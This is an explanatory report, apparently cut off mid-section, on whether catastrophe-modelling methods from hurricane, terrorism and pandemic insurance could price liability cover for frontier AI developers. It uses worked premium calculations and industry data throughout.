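# Can catastrophe modelling methods price liability for frontier AI failures?

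## How a catastrophe model turns possible events into a premium

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often rare disasters happen and what they cost insurers. The first commercial models dealt with natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Modelling firms now also sell versions for terrorism, pandemics, cyber attacks and large liability claims. The question here is whether the method could also work for artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Suppose one of them wants cover against the lawsuits that would follow if one of its models caused a disaster. No such disaster has happened, so the insurer has no past claims to average. It still has to quote a premium and decide how much money to hold for possible claims.

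### Why past claims are not enough

Insurers can price most cover from past claims. A car insurer adds up a few years of claims, adjusts them for inflation and divides by the number of cars to get a fair estimate of next year's cost per car. This method is unreliable for rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 78% chance that a 25-year record will contain none, and the cover will look as if it costs nothing to provide. If the record contains one, the average implies a disaster every 25 years, which is four times too often. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), insurers commonly worked from five to 25 years of catastrophe losses.

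A longer record is of limited help because the property at risk keeps changing. In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Clark (1986) cites the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars when adjusted for inflation. Some estimates of what the same earthquake would have cost in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion, because by then there was far more property to damage.

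Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) a year later, proposed simulating the hazard instead of extrapolating from past losses. Insurers had few claims from severe hurricanes, but US government agencies had 86 years of data on the storms themselves, including 113 that made landfall. Clark's model took the frequency and strength of storms from those data, the damage from engineering studies, and the property at risk from the insurer's current books. The insurer could update the inputs to account for population growth and repair costs. The method can therefore work with few claims if there is a good record of the hazard, which is much harder to obtain for terrorist attacks, for example.

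Few insurers took the results seriously at first. Clark later recalled in Business Insurance that before 1992 people put the worst case at about $7 billion. The first hurricane model produced losses of up to $60 billion, and even companies that used the models did not believe the numbers. On August 24, 1992, Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami, and within hours AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), of AIR, recall that the estimate met general scepticism. Insured losses eventually totalled $15.5 billion.

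*Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) lists nine insurers that failed as a direct result of Hurricane Andrew, and a tenth that failed because it had to help pay the others' claims. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites a higher count, of at least 16 failures over 1992 and 1993. By early 1993, 39 insurers intended to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies, partly because they had learned from model results how much they could lose. Rating agencies began to require estimates of catastrophe losses. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) reported that a new group of companies in Bermuda had built their whole business on the models, whereas insurers had earlier relied mostly on rules of thumb.

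In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) disputed that Hurricane Andrew was a freak event. Clark wrote that Andrew was about as intense as Hurricane Hugo, which had struck South Carolina three years earlier, but that the Miami area had nearly four times as many people as Charleston.

Andrew only partly vindicated the models. AIR made its $13 billion estimate after landfall, when it already knew the storm's track and strength, so the estimate tested the damage calculations and the property data but not the yearly chance of such a storm. Clark had conceded in 1986 that there was no actual data to check the model's final output against, and that one could only examine the assumptions behind it. Six years after Andrew, Lecomte and Gahagan still described the models as unproven.

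### The four modules

Current models keep the structure of that first one. The American Academy of Actuaries describes four modules, each passing its results to the next. The modelling firm Moody's calls them the event, hazard, vulnerability and financial modules.

The event module takes in historical records and expert judgement. What comes out is an event set: a list of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate. A rate of 0.01 means one such event per hundred years on average. In Clark's hurricane model the computer first drew the number of landfalls in a simulated year. It then placed each storm somewhere on the coast between Texas and Maine and gave it a central pressure, a radius, a forward speed and a direction of travel. Several stretches of coast had seen no hurricane since 1900, and Clark smoothed the frequencies along the coastline because an empty record did not prove that the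 risk there was zero. Meteorologists set the upper and lower bounds for each variable, somewhat subjectively, as the paper admits. The model ran through 2,000 simulated years. The catalogue behind Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) has 100,000. (Verisk has owned AIR since 2002.)

The hazard module calculates each event's intensity at every place it reaches. The result is a map of ground motion for an earthquake, or of water depth for a flood. Clark's model calculated a wind speed for each zip code, and that speed fell with distance from the band of strongest winds and with time since landfall.

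Next, the vulnerability module combines the intensity at each site with data about the building there, such as its age, construction and value. It estimates the average share of the value that the owner loses and the spread around that average, because similar houses in the same wind can suffer quite different damage. Structural engineers derive these relationships from laboratory tests, damage surveys and claims. The results depend on accurate property data. In one case in Verisk's *Analytics in Action* (2020), placing buildings at the centre of their city rather than at their exact addresses cut the expected yearly loss by 77%.

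The financial module applies the terms of the insurance contracts to the damage and works out who pays how much. Its most important terms are these:

- The **limit** is the most that a policy pays.
- The **attachment point** is the size of loss at which the policy starts to pay. Insurers give the two together, so that "$15 million excess of $5 million" means a policy that pays nothing on a $4 million loss, $7 million on a $12 million loss, and $15 million on any loss of $20 million or more. Such a slice of the loss is a layer.
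- **Reinsurance** is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, often as a layer above what they can bear.
- A **catastrophe bond** does a similar job with investors' money: they receive interest, and they lose some or all of what they put in if a defined disaster occurs. AIR Worldwide's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact* credits the storm with ultimately prompting the development of such securities.

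An insurer's expected loss can depend as much on contract terms as on the weather. The American Academy of Actuaries ran a hypothetical set of Florida homes through a hurricane model with a 2% deductible, the amount a homeowner pays before the insurer does. The deductible cut the insurer's expected loss by 73% in inland Orange County but by only 20% in coastal Monroe County, where storms tend to do severe damage.

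### From a list of losses to a price

After the last module the insurer has a list of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. The starting point for a premium is the average annual loss, the mean yearly loss over all the simulated years. To find it, one multiplies each event's loss by its rate and adds up the results. Take an invented portfolio that only three events can hit:

| Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Rate × loss² (in $m²) |
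|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $100m | $2m | 200 |
| 0.01 | $500m | $5m | 2,500 |
| 0.002 | $5bn | $10m | 50,000 |
| Total | | $17m | 52,700 |

The rarest event contributes $10 million of the $17 million average annual loss, although it occurs only once in 500 years on average. Real portfolios can depend even more on rare events. According to AIR Worldwide's *Modeling Fundamentals FAQs on Average Annual Loss*, losses rarer than 1 in 500 years make up about 15% of the average annual loss from earthquakes in California, but more than 80% in the New Madrid zone of the central United States.

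No insurer would take on this portfolio for $17 million a year. In about 97 years out of 100 nothing happens, and then one day it may owe $5 billion, which $17 million a year would take almost three centuries to build up. It needs capital behind it, and the owners of that capital want a return. The American Academy of Actuaries accordingly gives the formula

Premium = average annual loss + risk load + expenses

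where the risk load pays for the capital held against bad years. A common way to set the load is as a multiple of the standard deviation of the yearly loss, a measure of how widely the loss swings around its average. If events arrive independently and each always causes the same loss, the standard deviation is the square root of the last column's total:

√52,700 ≈ $230 million

A risk load of 0.3 standard deviations, or $69 million, brings the premium before expenses to about $86 million, five times the average annual loss. If expenses are 27% of the final premium, as in the Academy's examples, the customer pays about $118 million.

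The multiple of 0.3 is a choice. Verisk mentions 0.2 as once common in reinsurance pricing, which would give a premium of about $63 million before expenses. In the Academy's Florida examples, the load is twice the average annual loss for hurricane wind and half the average annual loss for tornadoes, which do smaller and steadier damage. Because the formula squares each loss, it is very sensitive to the largest one. The $5 billion event accounts for 95% of the total under the square root. Without it, the premium before expenses would drop from $86 million to about $23 million, so nearly three quarters of the price comes from one event that the insurer will probably never experience.

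The example also leaves out the spread of losses each event might cause, which Homer and Li (2017) include in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*. Their illustration has three events with annual rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and average losses of 500, 300 and 200. The average annual loss is 180 and the standard deviation is 737. If each event always caused its average loss, the standard deviation would be only about 232. Uncertainty about how severe an event will be can therefore add more to the standard deviation than uncertainty about whether it will happen.

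Most buyers and sellers deal in layers. Consider the layer of $500 million above $500 million. The two smaller events never trigger it, since a $500 million loss only just reaches the attachment point. The largest event exhausts it. The expected loss is therefore 0.002 × $500 million, or $1 million a year. The same arithmetic prices the rest:

| Part of each loss | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Premium before expenses |
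|---|---|---|---|
| First $500m | $8m | $57m | $25m |
| $500m above $500m | $1m | $22m | $8m |
| $4bn above $1bn | $8m | $179m | $62m |

The middle layer costs $8 million a year, nearly eight times its expected loss, because the seller puts $500 million at risk. The three layers' premiums add up to about $94 million, more than the $86 million for the whole, because a single insurer that carries everything does not need three separate cushions.

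### The bad years

Insurers use an exceedance probability curve to estimate how much they could lose in a really bad year, which an average and a standard deviation don't show. For each size of loss, the curve gives the chance that a year's loss will be larger. In the invented portfolio, the chance of any loss is about 3.1% a year. The chance of losing more than $100 million is about 1.2%, and of losing more than $500 million about 0.2%.

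Reading the curve in the other direction gives the probable maximum loss, which is the loss exceeded with a stated small yearly chance, such as 1 in 200. Here the 1-in-200 loss is $500 million and the 1-in-1,000 loss is $5 billion. The name is misleading, because the figure is neither probable nor a maximum, and a 1-in-200 loss can happen two years in a row. Homer and Li warn that people also use the term loosely. Some mean the largest single event in a year and others mean the year's total. In a year with one loss of 500 and another of 300, the largest event is 500 and the total is 800.

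For natural catastrophes, firms now calculate such curves for most of the insured world. Verisk covers more than 120 countries and regions, and its figures for 2026 are:

| Measure of yearly insured losses worldwide | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $171bn |
| Exceeded with a chance of 1 in 20 | $309bn |
| Exceeded with a chance of 1 in 100 | $477bn |
| Exceeded with a chance of 1 in 250 | $606bn |

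The $171 billion is a long-run average, not a forecast for any one year, as Verisk (2026) stressed when publishing it. Actual losses over the last five years averaged $139 billion, adjusted for inflation and growth in property. Verisk attributes below-average years to luck. That is quite possible, but five years are far too few to tell, because rare years with very large losses account for so much of the average.

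The estimate has also risen a good deal from $87 billion in 2021. Verisk reports that insured property grew by about 7% a year over that time, which alone would have raised the estimate only to about $122 billion. Much of the rise must therefore come from newly modelled regions and revised views of the risk. This is the most mature branch of the field, with abundant physical data.

Catastrophe modelling for liability is much less developed. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), a draft of the professional standard for US actuaries, no longer treats past insurance losses as the default basis for catastrophe estimates. But it cautions that models of liability disasters that are in early stages of development may not give reliable estimates. It also notes other difficulties, such as claims that surface long after the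 harm and mass lawsuits that depend on changing law. Where no reliable model exists, the draft points actuaries to scenario analysis, which means estimating the cost of specific hypothetical events without necessarily assigning each a probability. A scenario can show what an insurer would owe if the event happened, but calculating an average annual loss also requires an estimate of how often such events occur.

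### Setting prices, holding capital and rewarding safety

Insurers use a catastrophe model to set premiums, decide how much capital to hold, and reward customers who make themselves safer. A model can be good enough for one of these purposes but poor for another.

A credible premium requires credible estimates of how often events occur. If the $5 billion event in the example came once in 250 years instead of once in 500, the average annual loss would rise from $17 million to $27 million, and an insurer unsure which frequency is right has to charge for that uncertainty as well. Even if the price is correct, competition may lower it. Clark observed that after some years without a disaster, insurers start competing for business that looks profitable and may bid the charge for catastrophes down to nothing. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* notes that model output is just one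 input to insurance rates, alongside expenses, profit targets and the cost of reinsurance.

The capital an insurer needs depends on the far end of the curve. US insurance regulators include probable maximum losses in the formula they use to judge whether an insurer has enough capital, and the rating agency AM Best asks companies for their 1-in-100 wind loss and their 1-in-250 earthquake loss. Any such cut-off ignores how large the losses beyond it could be. An insurer that held capital to the 1-in-200 standard for the invented portfolio would keep $500 million, and the largest event would ruin it, even though the price included $10 million a year for that event.

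An insurer that sells only the $500 million layer cannot lose more than that limit to one event, however wrong its rates are. But limits add up when one event hits many policies, a build-up that insurers call accumulation. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that insuring 1,000 homes scattered across Florida may be no problem, while insuring 1,000 on the coast around Miami could expose the company to an unacceptable loss.

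To reward safer behaviour, an insurer runs the model with and without a precaution and discounts the premium to reflect the difference in expected loss. In the Academy's example, hurricane shutters on a home in Monroe County reduce the average annual loss from $2,872 to $2,479, which justifies a discount of 13.7%. In Hillsborough County, where storms are weaker, the same shutters justify a discount of 22.1%. These discounts depend mainly on the vulnerability module, which estimates how much shutters reduce the damage from a given wind. If the modeller set every hurricane's rate at half its true value, both loss figures would be half what they should be and the premium would be far too low, but the percentage discount would be the same.

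## Terrorism: estimating attacks by an adversary who adapts

Until September 11, 2001, American businesses had terrorism insurance without asking for it. Standard commercial policies either mentioned terrorism or did not exclude it (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, 2026), and insurers charged nothing extra. Insurance is called silent cover when the policy neither names nor excludes the risk and the insurer charges no premium for it.

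The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the US Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two thirds of that. Most of the damage was on a 16-acre site, where property, business interruption and workers' compensation policies all paid out at once. Insurers had not tracked how much they could lose at a single location.

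Within months of the September 11 attacks, insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and by early 2002 most regulators had agreed. Owners of large buildings could no longer get terrorism cover. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, by the modelling firm RMS, reports that the rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages for this reason. RMS built its first terrorism model in 2002, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act late that year.

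### Where attackers strike

Unlike hurricanes, terrorists study defences and change their plans, so RMS could not take its event set from nature. By about 2013 its model had more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets worldwide, covering 35 types of attack, from a 600-pound car bomb to a nuclear explosion.

RMS estimates which attacks are likely by assuming that terrorists want as much damage as possible for their effort, a ratio it calls attack leverage. This assumption favours famous buildings in crowded cities, and weapons that are cheap and easy to get. Home-made bombs therefore rank above advanced weapons, which are unreliable and need laboratories that few groups have a safe place to run. New York accounts for 41% of the model's average annual loss, and New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington together account for 76%.

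Security changes the ranking of targets. Gordon Woo, the chief architect of the RMS model, gives several examples in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005). After two US embassies in Africa were bombed in 1998, the US government fortified or moved dozens of others. In 2003 terrorists in Istanbul scouted the relocated American mission, found it too well guarded, and bombed the British consulate and a bank instead. The next year, terrorists in Madrid attacked commuter trains. Woo models such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does. It assumes only that attackers act consistently on their own preferences, however repugnant.

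A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a group attempts one attack every ten years on average, and picks whichever of two targets offers the greater expected damage. The owner of the tower then hires guards:

| | Tower | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if an attack succeeds | $10bn | $4bn |
| Chance of success, no guards | 50% | 60% |
| Expected damage per attempt, no guards | $5bn | $2.4bn |
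| Chance of success, tower guarded | 20% | 60% |
| Expected damage per attempt, tower guarded | $2bn | $2.4bn |

Without guards, the group attacks the tower, and the average annual loss is a tenth of $5 billion, or $500 million. Once the tower is guarded, the group switches to the station, and the loss is $240 million. The station's insurer bears all of that loss, even though its customer has changed nothing. A model with fixed targets would assume the group still attacks the tower and put the loss at $200 million. If a successful attack on the station cost $8 billion instead of $4 billion, guarding the tower would reduce the total loss by only 4%.

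Attackers' ability to switch targets complicates discounts for safety. Hurricane shutters on one house do not make the storm worse for the neighbours, so an insurer can credit the owner with the full reduction in damage. Guards at a tower may send attackers elsewhere, so they may justify a large discount from the tower's insurer and still prevent little harm overall. Woo expected that as insurers insisted on better security at commercial buildings, more of the risk would move to public places such as railways. People who misuse AI models can likewise switch to a less protected model when one developer blocks them.

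### How many attempts, and how many succeed

Game theory can rank targets, but it cannot be used to estimate how often anyone will attempt an attack. For this, modellers have relied on expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities in a structured way and combining their answers. The method of combining them can change the estimate a good deal. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a major attack at 1 in 5, 1 in 20 and 1 in 100. The ordinary average of their answers is 8.7%, while the geometric average, which gives less weight to the highest figure, is 4.6%. For an attack that costs $10 billion, the average annual loss is $870 million using the ordinary average and $460 million using the geometric average.

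AIR, now Verisk, built its terrorism model around the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation. Former intelligence and law enforcement officials separately estimated the frequency of attacks and the likely targets and weapons, then revised their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. RMS also consulted a network of terrorism specialists, as Woo (2004) notes in *Managing the Risk of Terrorism?*, but it derived the choice of target from rules about the attacker's gain. When security improves at one site, these rules change the probability of attack at all the others. Experts who estimate the probabilities directly have to work out that change themselves, but they can allow for attackers who do not maximise damage.

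Most plots fail, and RMS makes the chance of failure depend on the number of people involved, since each of them might talk to a relative or an informer. If each member had an independent 10% chance of giving the plot away (an invented figure), a two-person plot would escape detection 81% of the time, a ten-person plot 35% of the time, and a plot with 19 members, the number of hijackers on September 11, 14% of the time. RMS cites Osama bin Laden's instruction that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten operatives.

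Attackers face a similar trade-off when they strike several targets at once. Woo points out that simultaneous attacks preserve surprise and can succeed even if some of them fail, as some of the bombs in Madrid did. But they take more preparation and more people, any of whom may expose the whole plan.

Governments tighten security after a successful attack, so the model lowers the chance of another. Woo argues that major terrorist attacks should not be treated as independent, as storms often are in hurricane models. If attacks arrived independently at an average of one every two years, about one year in 70 would bring three or more. Woo considers three separate major attacks in a year far less likely, because the government would respond to the first. The adjustment is useful to an insurer worried about several large losses in one year, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of the first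 attack.

### What insurers get from the models

RMS published losses for some of its most severe scenarios, before the effect of any policy terms:

| Simulated attack | Total loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion (5 kilotons), Chicago | $530bn | 300,000 |
| Anthrax (75 kg), Philadelphia | $216bn | 60,000 |
| Dirty bomb, New York | $127bn | Few |
| Anthrax (1 kg), Philadelphia | $44bn | 10,000 |
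| Sarin gas (1,000 kg), New York | $17bn | 2,000 |

US property and liability insurers had a combined surplus of about $600 billion at the time, so the Chicago scenario would have used up nearly all of it. Insurers almost always exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where the law lets them. RMS found that losses from terrorism were comparable to those from severe winter storms and tornadoes at return periods of 100 to 500 years, and to those from hurricanes and earthquakes at longer return periods.

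RMS also reports that the standard deviation of the annual loss is almost six times its average. If the insurer adds a risk load of 0.3 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the premium before expenses would be about 2.8 times the average annual loss, even if the insurer knew every frequency exactly.

Underwriters can use much of this without relying on the frequencies. They can place a simulated truck bomb beside a landmark, add up what they would owe on the surrounding buildings, and stop selling policies there once the total gets too high. Woo adds that RMS gave its clients several "Risk Outlooks" so they could test a decision against different assumptions about the threat.

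The US Treasury asks insurers for similar calculations every year. It describes one hypothetical attack, without giving a probability, and each insurer estimates its losses. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office reports that estimated losses from a 2025 scenario in Newark, New Jersey, totalled about $1.5 billion for the insurers required to respond. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with disruption of the cloud services that run there. Estimated losses were about $14.6 billion, nearly nine tenths of them from cyber policies.

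Both figures leave out liability claims. The Treasury has asked about them only once, in 2020, because insurers find it hard to project how people would sue over an attack that someone else committed. Liability made up an estimated 12% of insured losses from September 11. Lawsuits would be the main loss for the developer of an AI model that contributed to a disaster, so an AI insurer would most need estimates of liability, which terrorism models are weakest at providing.

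### Damage is easier to estimate than frequency

Woo regards estimating the loss from a given weapon and target as essentially a technical problem. Engineers can simulate a blast and check the results against experiments and past bombings. In Jakarta in 2003, a car bomb exploded about 25 metres short of the entrance to the Marriott hotel. Blast modelling suggested that it would have caused about one and a half times as much damage at the entrance. A result like this can support advice on where to put barriers, whatever the yearly chance of an attack. Some uncertainty remains about how individual buildings respond, of the same kind as in earthquake models.

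Frequency is much harder to model. Woo argues that it can be done because terrorism is a controlled process, in which attackers want to do more than they can and security services limit how often they succeed. On this view, an analyst needs to estimate only how many plots there are and what share of them succeed, not when or where a group will strike. RMS counts plots that led to court convictions, about 30 in the decade after September 11, and adds the few that the authorities missed. It then estimates how many would have succeeded, allowing for the size of each plot and the chance of technical failure. The firm says the result closely matches the frequency in its model.

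Counting near misses is a sensible way to deal with a short record of disasters and could also suit frontier AI, but the evidence for terrorism is thin. RMS lists three major plotters whom the US authorities failed to stop between 2001 and early 2013, and whose bombs all failed. The Boston Marathon bombers followed. Four cases in about 12 years are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 11 years to almost one a year. The convictions add information, but they also reflect police methods, since an undercover operation can produce a conviction for a plot that would not otherwise have led to an attack. RMS concedes that many of the plotters were amateurs "with more enthusiasm than skill".

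The record of past attacks is even less useful for estimating the largest ones. Woo proposes estimating the chance of nuclear terrorism with an event tree, which breaks the attack into steps, such as obtaining the material and smuggling it, and gives each a probability. This makes the assumptions visible, but errors in the probabilities multiply. An analyst who overestimates each of five successive probabilities by a factor of two will get an answer 32 times too high.

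The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the Treasury in 2026 that terrorism remains "fundamentally an uninsurable risk", partly because insurers cannot predict when attacks will occur. This is not a convincing argument against estimating frequency, since nobody can predict the year of an earthquake either. A more troubling problem is that the yearly rate of attacks depends on politics and policing. RMS says that terrorism risk cannot be modelled in countries with weak security services, except at a few heavily guarded sites. Its American frequencies therefore assume that US security services will stay effective. The firm replies that governments spend more when the threat rises, which is plausible but was not enough to prevent the 2001 attacks.

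RMS also calls it conservative to assume that terrorists maximise damage, because less capable ones would cause smaller losses. That is reasonable for the national total, but not for every policy. An attacker with other motives may strike a town that the model ranks as nearly safe, where an insurer would have charged too little. RMS had a commercial interest in all these arguments, since it sold the model and published its paper during a debate over renewing the federal programme.

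### The federal backstop

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the 2002 Act created, is a backstop: a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers bear. Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial policy, on broadly the same terms as for other causes of loss. They may set their own price, subject to state law, and customers may decline. (Workers' compensation is an exception, because state law requires it to include terrorism.) The Federal Insurance Office gives the current terms:

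| Term | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism, with insurance losses of at least $5m |
| Trigger | Certified attacks must cost insurers more than $200m in a year |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible lines |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible |
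| Cap | Federal payments stop once total insured losses reach $100bn in a year |

Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of eligible premiums and $700 million of losses from a certified attack that meets the trigger. It pays its $200 million deductible and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for losses above the $100 billion cap, so victims of a larger attack would go partly unpaid.

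The government charges insurers no premium for this promise but recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. If insurers' own payments stay below a set amount ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must recover 140% of the federal spending that falls under this rule. In the example, that could mean surcharges of up to $560 million. For all but the largest attacks, other policyholders eventually bear the cost, and the government mainly supplies cash when insurers need it. A government designing a backstop for AI would face the same choice between charging in advance and recovering the money later.

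The programme expires on December 31, 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differed on key thresholds, so the chambers still had to agree on one text (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

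Woo hoped in 2005 that better risk assessment might eventually make the market less dependent on government support, but accepted that cautious insurers might still need a safety net. Two decades later, the Federal Insurance Office finds that private insurers still cannot absorb the risk. Better estimates of frequency would not solve this, because an insurer has to stay solvent after an attack as well as charge the right average price for the risk. Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer ACE, said before an earlier renewal of the government programme that the company would not offer terrorism cover without it, and called ACE's income from such cover "a rounding error".

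### Premiums without certified losses

The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism, not even the Boston bombing. From 2003 to 2025, insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, or $2.8 billion a year, excluding captives (insurers that companies set up to cover themselves). These facts alone don't show that the cover was far too expensive.

But 23 quiet years reveal little about rare attacks. Suppose that the only risk were a repeat of September 11, at $59 billion:

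| True yearly chance | Chance of 23 years without one | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% | $5.9bn |
| 1 in 20 | 31% | $3.0bn |
| 1 in 50 | 63% | $1.2bn |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | $0.6bn |

The premiums would not have covered even the average loss at 1 in 20, but would have been nearly five times the average loss at 1 in 100. This calculation ignores smaller attacks, inflation and the federal share, and insurers also need to pay expenses and earn a return on capital. The record fits 1 in 100 better but is far from ruling out 1 in 20, because the lack of certified losses is good evidence only against frequencies above roughly one such attack every eight years.

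The premiums also don't show what insurers believe the risk to be. From 2023 to 2025, terrorism cover made up between 2.3% and 2.8% of the premium on policies that charged for it, and policies accounting for about 31% of premiums included it free. The broker Aon told the Treasury that prices for property terrorism cover had fallen by about 80% since the programme began. Fewer plots or better models could explain some of the fall, but so could the federal backstop, which insurers pay nothing for in advance, and competition after years without a loss, which Clark had described for hurricanes.

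Insurers charge some customers much more than others for terrorism cover. In 2025 they charged an average of $27 per $1 million of cover when terrorism was part of a broader policy, and $554 when customers bought a separate terrorism policy under the programme. The Federal Insurance Office takes this as a sign that the separate policies go to properties at higher risk. Underwriters may well be right about which buildings are more likely targets, but, as with the discount for hurricane shutters, the ratio between two prices can be right even when the estimate of how often attacks happen is wrong.

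## Pandemics: good disease models and unforeseen claims

A pandemic is easier to model than a terrorist campaign because a virus cannot deliberately plan around its target's defences. Epidemiologists have had workable equations for the spread of disease for about a century, and modelling firms were selling pandemic models to life insurers well before COVID-19. During the pandemic, life insurers paid record claims without much trouble. Property insurers had mostly not thought of pandemics as their risk, and they lost billions of dollars when governments closed their customers' businesses.

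### From an outbreak to a death claim

AIR Worldwide's *The AIR Pandemic Model* describes an event set of nearly one million simulated outbreaks over 500,000 years. Simulating each outbreak requires a frequency, a starting place, a transmissibility (how easily the disease spreads) and a virulence (how sick it makes people), according to AIR Worldwide's *Going Viral Preparing for the Next Pandemic* (2016).

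Estimates of pandemic frequency rest on few events. Influenza caused four pandemics in the hundred years to 2017, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. That count is statistically compatible with average rates from one every 10 years to one every 92 years. Including other diseases, such as Ebola and SARS, adds mostly outbreaks that stayed small. All of these outbreaks were natural, so they can't be used to estimate how often someone will deliberately release a pathogen, perhaps one designed with the help of an AI model.

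Once an outbreak starts, a compartment model calculates its spread. The simplest version divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered or dead (R), and moves people between these groups day by day:

New infections per day = β × I × S/N

New recoveries and deaths per day = γ × I

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. AIR adds a group for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on, and connects local populations through flights and commuting.

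The ratio β/γ, known as R₀, is the number of people whom the first case infects on average. If an infected person infects 0.4 people a day and stays infectious for five days, R₀ is 2. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, solves the equation

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

Multiplying z by the fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) gives the death toll:

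| R₀ | Share infected | Deaths per million people, 0.1% fatality | Deaths per million people, 2% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 310 | 6,300 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 580 | 11,700 |
| 2 | 80% | 800 | 15,900 |
| 3 | 94% | 940 | 18,800 |

Transmissibility affects the death toll much more when R₀ is close to 1 than when it is above 2, because above 2 the disease already reaches most people. Going from 2 to 3 adds only 18% to the deaths. Fatality rates can vary by a factor of 20 or more between pathogens, and deaths rise in proportion to them. The far end of the exceedance probability curve therefore depends mainly on how often a disease emerges that is both fairly contagious and unusually deadly. The main historical case is the 1918 influenza, which AIR estimates killed between 20 million and 100 million people.

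The model represents the public response as a fall in β. Closures that cut contacts by 40% lower an R₀ of 2 to 1.2 and, if they last for the whole epidemic, reduce deaths by about 60%. Vaccines move people straight out of the susceptible group. AIR's model includes vaccines, antiviral drugs and travel restrictions, all of which reduce a life insurer's claims.

The last step converts deaths into claims, by age:

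Claims = sum over age groups of (insured people × share infected × fatality rate × payment per death)

The ages of the people who die can affect life insurance claims as much as the number of deaths. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 people aged 40 for $200,000 each and 100,000 people aged 75 for $20,000 each. A disease that kills 0.1% of the younger group and 1% of the older group causes 1,100 deaths and $40 million in claims. Swapping the two death rates still gives 1,100 deaths but raises the claims to $202 million.

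AIR estimated that a virus like the 1918 influenza could cost life insurers worldwide more than $50 billion today. AIR reports that its modelled death rates compare well with those of the four influenza pandemics, once it allows for medical progress. This is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, since the developers knew the outcomes of all four when they built it.

### What life insurers paid

The Society of Actuaries (2022) notes that until COVID-19, insurers judged pandemic risk mostly from a few historical examples, above all the 1918 influenza pandemic. The new virus belonged to a different family, the coronaviruses. AIR's event set already included coronaviruses, while the RMS model counted them only as part of a general category of emerging diseases.

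US insurers paid $73.7 billion in death benefits in 2019, $85.5 billion in 2020 and $94.5 billion in 2021, according to Ross and Woleben (2022). Payments over 2020 and 2021 were about $33 billion higher than if they had stayed at the 2019 level, although some of the increase would have happened anyway as people bought more cover. The trade association of US life insurers called the rise in 2020 the largest since the 1918 epidemic (ACLI 2022). At the end of 2021, life insurers as a group still had more than twice the capital that regulators required.

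Forecasts made during the pandemic were poor. The reinsurer Munich Re first expected €200 million of life and health claims from COVID-19 in 2021, then raised its forecast to €400 million and later €600 million. Actual claims were €785 million (Dyson, 2022). Its finance chief blamed new variants. The company still made a profit of €2.93 billion that year, more than it had predicted. A model can therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly four without seriously harming an insurer that has enough capital for that kind of loss.

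Life insurers were also fortunate that COVID-19 mostly killed old people, who tend to have smaller policies. Insurers could afford this pandemic, but their results don't show that they could have afforded one that killed as many young adults as COVID-19 killed old people.

### Closed businesses and the courts

In 2020, property and casualty cover accounted for slightly over €3 billion of the €3.4 billion that Munich Re lost to COVID-19 in reinsurance. Swiss Re (2021) put its total for the year at $3.9 billion, of which about $1 billion came from life and health reinsurance, according to the trade publication Intelligent Insurer. The balance shifted in 2021, as deaths continued and property insurers' new claims dwindled:

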